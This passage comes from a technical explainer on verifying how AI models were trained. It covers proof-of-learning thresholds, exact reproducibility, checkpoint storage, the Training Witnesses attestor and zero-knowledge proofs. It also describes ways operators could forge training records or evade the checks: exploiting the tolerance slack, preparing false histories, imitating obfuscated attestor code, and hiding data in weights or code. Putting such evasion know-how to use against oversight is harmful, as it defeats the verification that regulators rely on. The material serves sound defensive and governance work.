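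Fang and colleagues attribute the weakness partly to the threshold. Nobody has a precise model of how rounding noise affects training, so the verifier can't choose a threshold that accepts every honest step and rejects every forged one. The verifier also checks only some of the updates and selects them by a known rule, so an attacker can influence which ones it checks. They conclude that developing a provably robust version requires a better understanding of optimization in deep learning.

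They consider commitments a promising direction. A series of dated quotes would help against a thief, who gets the model only after its release and can't obtain quotes from before then. It would give less protection against an operator who prepared a false history before sending the first digest.

The other solution is to make training exactly repeatable, which leaves no tolerance for a forger to exploit. The verifier then needs only to hash its result and compare the digest with the one in the log. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, review two ways of doing this:

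- A software library called RepOps fixes the order of floating-point operations, so that different types of hardware produce identical bits.
- Another method calculates in higher precision, rounds after intermediate steps and logs selected rounding decisions for the verifier to follow.

Exact repeatability slows training. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports an overhead of 1.6 to 8.2 percent for a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100 accelerators. The slowdown can be much larger when several accelerators share the work within each layer. Deterministic settings reduced communication bandwidth by 64 to 89 percent in that arrangement, and the paper proposes writing special software to avoid the loss.

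If the verifier has to accept some tolerance, shorter segments are safer because rounding differences have less time to grow. But shorter segments mean more checkpoints to store.

### What the operator has to store and disclose

Saving a 980 GB checkpoint of the 70-billion-parameter model every hour for three months takes about 2.1 petabytes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider saving the weights after every step. For a model with 405 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, 100 steps take up 81 TB, which they call modest for a large cluster. Saving every step of a whole run would take far more storage. If training is exactly repeatable, the operator can keep fewer checkpoints and recreate the missing ones when the verifier asks for them.

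To re-run a segment, the verifier needs its data batches and the complete checkpoint it starts from. Merkle proofs let the operator reveal only those batches, so most of the data stays secret. But a late checkpoint may be nearly as valuable as the finished model, and a developer is unlikely to give one to a competitor or a foreign government. The two sides could agree on a neutral party to do the re-running, or the verifier's staff could do it on isolated machines at the developer's site. In the second case, the verifier has to make sure that those machines really perform its calculation, which brings back some of the problems with hardware that the operator controls.

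The verifier also has to check the weights that training started from. If they were random, the verifier can regenerate them from the recorded seed and confirm that they contain nothing learned from undeclared data. Fine-tuning starts from an existing model, so the verifier needs a similar record for that model, as with AICert.

If training started from random weights and is exactly repeatable, a verifier could re-run every segment using only the declared data. Reproducing the released weights this way would be evidence that the job didn't need any other data to produce them, which a quote can't provide. Even then, the verifier has to inspect the code, because the training program could contain a hidden copy of U. The verifier also has to check the declared data for malicious examples, as Berghoff points out.

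### Training Witnesses

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) move the re-running to the trainer's own machine and do it during training. A program called an attestor replays randomly chosen updates and signs a certificate of the results. The verifier checks the certificate without repeating any training or storing the intermediate checkpoints. The immediate aim is to let researchers who publish a result prove what they did, and the system comes with a public leaderboard of certified runs.

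The software handles each update as follows:

1. It records a fingerprint of the weights and the optimizer's data, along with a hash of the batch.
2. After the update, it records new fingerprints of the weights and the optimizer's data.
3. It derives a random number from the record so far, which decides whether to replay the update. In the experiments, it replayed about 1 percent of them.
4. For a replay, it repeats the update with a stored copy of the compiled training program and compares the results.
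5. It signs the record and links it to the previous one, using a new key for each record.

Because the random number depends on results that the software has already recorded, the trainer can't decide to cheat only on updates that will escape a replay.

Hashing all the weights after every update would take too long, so the software computes a fingerprint by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix with fewer columns and hashing the much smaller result. Liu and Sharma prove that if the random matrix has *l* columns, altering *l* or fewer weights in a row changes the result, though altering more could leave it unchanged. The replay also compares one randomly chosen weight directly, which is more likely to catch a change that affects many weights. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so they tested separately how rounding affects the fingerprint.

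They also record a hash of every short run of tokens in each batch. A verifier can use these hashes to check whether a particular passage appeared in the training data, and the check can show that it did not.

The experiments covered language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. With the system, training a 2.02-billion-parameter model split across two accelerators took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The system detected changes to the training data with near certainty in the amounts that earlier research found sufficient to poison a model. In a test on a 100-million-parameter model, it also detected every attempt by the researchers to alter the model's behavior while preserving its fingerprint.

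Like any method that relies on sampling, replay can miss small amounts of cheating. If the software replays 1 percent of updates, it has a 99 percent chance of missing a single false update. With 300 false updates, it has about a 95 percent chance of replaying at least one. The proven guarantee is weaker for changes designed to leave the fingerprint intact, because the replay compares only one weight, which may not be among those altered.

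The system's practical version also assumes that the trainer can't imitate, extract or modify the attestor's code. That code and its signing keys are on the trainer's machine, and Liu and Sharma protect them with *white-box cryptography*, which hides keys inside deliberately obscure code. Some of the measuring software shares a Python environment with the trainer's program, and they describe its protection against tampering as best-effort.

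| Method | Protection for the signing key | Protection for the measuring software |
|---|---|---|
| Plain TPM | A separate chip or processor mode | None |
| TEE | Isolation by the processor | Isolation by the processor, if the image allows no access from inside |
| Training Witnesses, practical version | Obfuscated code | Obfuscated code and checks on the Python environment |

A TPM protects its key better than obfuscated code does, but it doesn't protect the measuring software. Training Witnesses makes that software harder to alter and doesn't require special hardware. This may be enough to discourage a researcher who wants a better place on a leaderboard. But a company with skilled engineers could study the attestor for months, and if they learned to imitate it, the company could sign certificates for training that never happened. Running the attestor in a TEE would replace the assumption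 that nobody can imitate it with trust in the processor's manufacturer, although the accelerator would need protection too. A verifier that re-runs the training segments itself doesn't need either assumption.

Liu and Sharma make no claim about the starting model's history. They assume that the verifier has the starting weights and can tell whether a trainer has hidden large amounts of information in them. This would be difficult to tell if someone else had already trained the model. They also limit the size of the recorded training program so that it can't contain a large hidden data set.

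### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a verifier check that a calculation followed given rules without seeing its private inputs, so the operator could keep its data and weights secret. *zkDL* (2023) introduced what it describes as the first such proof for deep learning training. Producing the proofs is still slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of low-rank fine-tuning, which trains only a small addition to the model, takes 122 to 249 seconds on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds each, proving 1,000 steps would take almost three days.

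Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that proving randomly chosen steps could make the method affordable for the largest models, and they estimate that a usable demonstration is about three years away. They have not yet measured the complete system. In their design, an auditor-controlled device also records traffic between the training machines, because a developer could otherwise commit to digests for computations its cluster never performed.
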